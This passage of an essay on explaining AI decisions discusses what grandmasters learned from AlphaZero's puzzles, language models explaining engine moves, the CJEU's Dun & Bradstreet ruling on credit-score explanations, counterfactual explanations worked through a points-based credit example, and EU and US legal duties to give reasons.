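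Both explanations may be true of the position, but neither is known to be AlphaZero's reason, because nobody has tested which of these facts the direction responds to. Researchers could start by moving the pawn between h6 and h7 in many positions and measuring how the direction's score changes.

The connection between this puzzle and the others for the same idea is even less clear. In a second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals. That description would fit many strong moves, and they acknowledge that the common element is not obvious.

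### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, also co-authored the 2021 study. Each player worked at home on three or four ideas, mostly different from the other players'. Each test had four puzzles per idea.

In the first phase, the players had two hours to solve the puzzles and write down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and never named or described the ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave wrong reasons for it.

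| Player (anonymous) | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would be stronger evidence. But applying the usual formula to the changes they publish gives a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the study is too small to rule it out confidently.

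The design can't separate learning an idea from the effects of practice. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just have learned to look for quiet, odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this strength look for such moves anyway. Their results with networks give some reason for concern, because student networks that trained on one idea's positions also improved on random positions. Unlike the networks, the grandmasters had no control group, which could have been a second group of players who studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test.

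Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so its training did little to favor moves that might lead a weaker one to make mistakes.

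### Whether showing examples is explaining

The study used puzzles grouped by theme, as chess teachers routinely do. Experts in other fields also teach by example when they can't put a judgement into words. A dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance might show a trainee twenty cases of it, and some similar rashes with a different cause. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. The dermatologist can test whether the trainee has learned it by showing him new cases, much as the third phase tested the grandmasters.

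Besides showing examples, a good teacher can point to the edge of the rash, correct a wrong guess about what matters, and choose the next case to suit the last mistake. She can do this even if she can't state a rule or, like many experts, is wrong about how she reaches her own verdicts. But the grandmasters had only a fixed set of lines. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, which would show them why it rejected those moves.

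AlphaZero's lines partly explain individual moves. They show what follows from the chosen move and from some alternatives, so a player can work out why one is better. The lines are a small selection from the search trace, in a notation that grandmasters read fluently. The player still has to notice that the pawn on h6 is what matters, but the lines are already explanatory by Lewis's standard.

Because the puzzles do not explain the idea that connects them, a player could learn to find the right moves without knowing that idea, much as MYCIN followed its tetracycline rule. Of the abilities on Hills's list, the third phase mainly tests whether a player can find the right answer in a new case. It tests less whether the player can say what would follow if one detail were different. Teaching by example can therefore pass on an expert's or a network's judgement before anyone can explain it.

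### Too much calculation or a missing concept

Several results support the complexity reading. AlphaZero's activity contains many familiar concepts, and at least some of them seem to affect its play. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the direction for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, and the best-fitting directions helped most. Grandmasters could usually follow a solution once they saw it. One, who had wanted to sacrifice a bishop, judged AlphaZero's modest pawn move "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

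In another puzzle, the grandmaster would have worried about keeping the queens on the board because of a possible attack, but AlphaZero had found a tactical answer. The grandmaster understood the concept but had not calculated that answer. Such cases suggest that AlphaZero often combines ordinary ideas in ways that take too much work for a person to check during a game.

Other results suggest that people and AlphaZero lack shared concepts. Even when they had the direction for an idea, the researchers could not say precisely what connected its puzzles. One idea involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found the right move for it in the first phase but rejected AlphaZero's move in the third, after seeing the solutions. This idea might need more examples. The direction might also not correspond to any single idea, and instead group positions that other versions of AlphaZero can learn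 together but that a chess player has no reason to connect.

A missing concept would be a different problem from the one in the kind reading, where the asthma network lacked information that the doctors had. Here the expert would lack a concept that the network has, and could learn it. If players learned to recognise the concept reliably and named it, later explanations could use the name.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed another chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy fell from about 85 per cent in early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's later processing is "alien". But McGrath and colleagues, who saw similar falls for some concepts in AlphaZero, point out that a network may have already used the information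 or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an unfamiliar concept has replaced a familiar one.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests more directly how well ordinary chess vocabulary can explain an engine's choices. Press and Golubev asked eight language models why Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each model had to name features of the board that were present after the better move and absent after the worse one, and write them as short programs. Press and Golubev then checked these features on 24 new positions: eight from the better move, eight from the worse move, and eight near misses, in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups.

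Many explanations failed on the near misses. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted one set of examples but was still true after the advantage had gone. When the models answered directly, their average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent. Press and Golubev then had each model collect features that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose from these the features that best fitted each move. The averages rose to between 17 and 30 per cent. Fifteen titled players preferred these explanations in 60 per cent of 232 comparisons, though the confidence interval, from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes an even split.

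The scores measure whether an explanation is true of the board. Press and Golubev say the scores don't test whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the relevant idea from a stock of mostly familiar ones, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, so low scores don't necessarily show that chess players lack the words for what makes these moves good. When the researchers looked at the answers and picked the best feature that any of the eight models had offered for each position, the average rose to 66 per cent, although picking with hindsight inflates that figure.

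## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain a credit score

A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can work through the replies herself, but someone with a bad credit score usually can't check the score, because the company doesn't disclose its program or other people's records. European law gives that person a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what the explanation must contain.

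In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically and rated her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about how it had reached the score. The firm went to court, claiming that it was protecting a trade secret and had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

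In 2019 an Austrian court decided against the firm, but CK received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the firm's existing answer sufficient. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, its formula, and the value it had given CK for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's answer.

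The firm gave CK information showing that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong and referred the case to the CJEU.

### What the court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a program alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this requires a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let that person contest the decision.

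A company can't meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, however accurately, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a program doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court said it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, and left the Vienna court to decide whether that was enough in CK's case.

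The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. If equal weighting does not account for the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling covers automated decisions in general, whether or not a neural network makes them. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU had already held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The 2025 judgment doesn't identify the kind of program that scored CK. "Equal weighting" suggests a program much simpler than a neural network, but she still could not tell why it had given her a low score.

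Some evidence supports the court's decision not to settle for more detail. In research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions, people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average, according to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog.

### Two explanations of one refusal

The court's suggestion about different data resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that a company can explain a decision by saying what would have had to be different for the person to get another result, without describing how its program works. For example, it could tell someone who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but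 the CJEU has since found one in it.

Suppose a phone company scores applicants by adding up points for three inputs, and accepts anyone with at least 40. One applicant's computational trace looks like this:

| Input | Her value | Points | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,600 | 2 for each €100 | 32 |
| Years at present address | 2 | 3 for each year | 6 |
| Bills missed in the past year | 1 | −10 for each bill | −10 |
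| Total | | | 28 |

The company refuses her because she is 12 points short. It could explain this in at least two ways:

- "If your income had been €2,200 a month, we would have accepted you" (44 + 6 − 10 = 40).
- "If you had lived at your address for six years, we would have accepted you" (32 + 18 − 10 = 40).

Both statements are true, contrastive and easy to understand. Wachter and colleagues prefer the one that changes the applicant's data least. To find it, they keep the program fixed and search for new data *x*′ that minimise

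λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is her real data, *f* is the program, *y*′ is the score she needs, and *d* measures how far the new data are from her own. They increase λ until the new score is close enough to the target. For the distance, they recommend

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, so half of all applicants are within that distance of the median. Dividing by it makes euros and years comparable. If the MAD is €400 for income and 5 years for time at an address, the first explanation has a distance of 600/400 = 1.5 and the second a distance of 4/5 = 0.8. The method therefore selects the second, though she can only increase her time at an address by waiting. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

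The first explanation might mislead her if she acts on it. Suppose she takes a job in another city that pays €2,200. Her time at her address falls to zero, so her score is 44 + 0 − 10 = 34, and the company refuses her again. The explanation was correct about the program, but it applied only if her income changed while everything else stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores causal links between the inputs. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without them, for example to look for mistakes in their data.

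But neither explanation mentions the missed bill, so neither would help her find a mistake about it. If the bill belonged to someone else with the same name, correcting the record would raise her score to 38, and an income of €1,700 would then be enough. A company that sent her only one of these explanations would probably not satisfy the CJEU, which requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used.

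The choice of distance matters for neural networks too. Wachter and colleagues trained a small one to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one student, a simpler measure of distance mainly raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which is far beyond the usual American scale. The measure above instead raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and left the grades unchanged. The student and the network were the same in both cases, so the explanation depends partly on which measure someone chooses.

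The method works less well on images. The smallest change that makes a network relabel a photograph may be scattered across the image and invisible to people. If a patient were told that the network would have classified her scan as healthy had its pixels been slightly different, the explanation would be accurate but useless to her.

### What neither explanation tells the applicant

Although a counterfactual can explain the refusal, neither explanation shows why people who have recently moved are more likely to miss payments. They may have less secure jobs, or their bills may still be going to their old addresses. If the bills are the problem, the company could send them by email and might then have no reason to give these customers lower scores. The program would give the same scores whichever reason was true, just as the pneumonia networks would have given the same predictions whether asthma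 was dangerous or protective.

Neither explanation shows whether it is fair to count years at an address, which may disadvantage young people and recent immigrants. Counterfactuals can sometimes expose unfair treatment. For both black students in the law school example, the suggested changes included being white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on their race. For the white students, the suggested changes did not include race, even though the same network used it. An explanation that leaves out race is therefore no evidence that race made no difference. Wachter and colleagues think that statistics on large numbers of decisions are a better way to find systematic bias. Even good statistics would not determine whether a company may use a factor that disadvantages immigrants but predicts missed payments, because that is a moral and legal judgement.

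A human credit officer might tell the same applicant that €1,600 a month leaves little to spare after rent, and that the missed bill suggests she is already struggling. She can dispute these reasons to expect trouble paying, as well as the figures. If she says she missed the bill because she was in hospital, the officer could decide to disregard the missed payment. He could also decide that a contract costing €10 a month needs less caution than a mortgage. As van Fraassen and Miller would expect, he can fit his answer to what she wants to know.

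But the officer may be no better able than the program to explain why some of the factors matter. If his employer tells him to prefer people who have lived at one address for years, he may be unable to justify the rule, just as many of the physicians Clancey interviewed could not justify theirs. He may also leave out something that influenced him, such as the applicant's accent.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

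Explaining a decision means stating what produced it, which is different from justifying it by giving reasons for thinking it right. If the officer refused the applicant because of her accent, he could still justify the refusal by pointing to her income. Her income might be a good enough reason to refuse her, even though it was not why he did.

John Zerilli and colleagues had earlier criticised the double standard for people and machines. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that a short statement of reasons is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided that it reliably predicts what the decision-maker does. For example, a council might ban tall buildings because it believes they would spoil the local parks and it wants to protect the parks. Residents who know this can challenge the belief or the aim without seeing scans of the councillors'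 brains.

Zerilli thinks the same kind of statement is often enough to explain a program that takes over a person's job. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating something as if it had beliefs and aims whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict. Zerilli's example is the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow. The short explanation "It treats snow as a sign of a wolf" lets us predict the network's mistakes and see that its answers are unjustified, and knowing the weights would add nothing to that judgement.

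He proposes that an explanation of a program is accurate enough if it predicts the program's decisions at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. That may be an easy standard to meet, given how poorly stockbrokers described their own weighting of evidence. He also argues that such programs have no hidden motives, unlike a parole officer who stands to gain from a prisoner's release. But a company that uses such a program may well have a motive to explain it misleadingly.

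A statement of reasons can also predict decisions well while hiding their real cause. Suppose a lender's program marks people down for living in certain postcodes, but the lender says it refuses people with low incomes. If most people in those postcodes are poor, the statement might correctly predict 95 of every 100 decisions. A well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes would be among the other five. Applicants would dispute the income requirement, when they might have had a much stronger case against the use of postcodes.

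Zerilli considers a similar case, in which a program predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. He concedes that an explanation citing race would be misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real pattern. It could help someone studying whom the program harms, but would be much less useful to a prisoner contesting his own score, who might not think to check his criminal record for errors.

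The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining an obscure program with a simpler model that does not match it perfectly, and recommends readable programs for important decisions instead. Zerilli replies that simplification isn't what makes such explanations misleading. He is right that a simplified explanation can name the real cause, but the simpler model's accurate predictions about ordinary applicants don't show that it does. A better test is to change one input at a time in the actual program. Raising an applicant's income while keeping her postcode the same would show that income made no difference. Counterfactuals that a company calculates this way can leave out a factor that mattered, as both explanations left out the missed bill, but they can't include one that the program doesn't use.

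Zerilli also accepts that a statement of reasons is not enough when a program relies on a correlation that nobody understands. Doctors could understand the link between asthma and survival, so they could judge whether to act on it. If nobody knows why time at an address predicts missed payments, telling the applicant that the program uses her time at an address gives her little basis for judging whether it should.

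### Other legal duties to explain

The GDPR right covers decisions that a program makes alone, including scores that strongly influence someone else's choice. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

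It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the official text on EUR-Lex postpones most duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the starting dates, does not postpone it. An unofficial guide to the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also lists no change to Article 86. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of such systems in Annex III, which has no later starting date.

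In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give people they refuse the specific reasons, either in an "adverse action notice" or on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender in 2025 could not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the rule allowed lenders to choose the main reasons by comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 34 points for income, 12 for years at their address and −6 for missed bills. The applicant in the example has 32, 6 and −10, so she falls short by 2, 6 and 4 points. Her notice would list her time at her address first and the missed bill second, although the bill appeared in neither counterfactual.

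The commentary let a lender write only "length of residence" in the notice, without adding that the period was too short. Lenders had to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant could not see what a factor had to do with repaying a debt, but they did not have to explain the connection.
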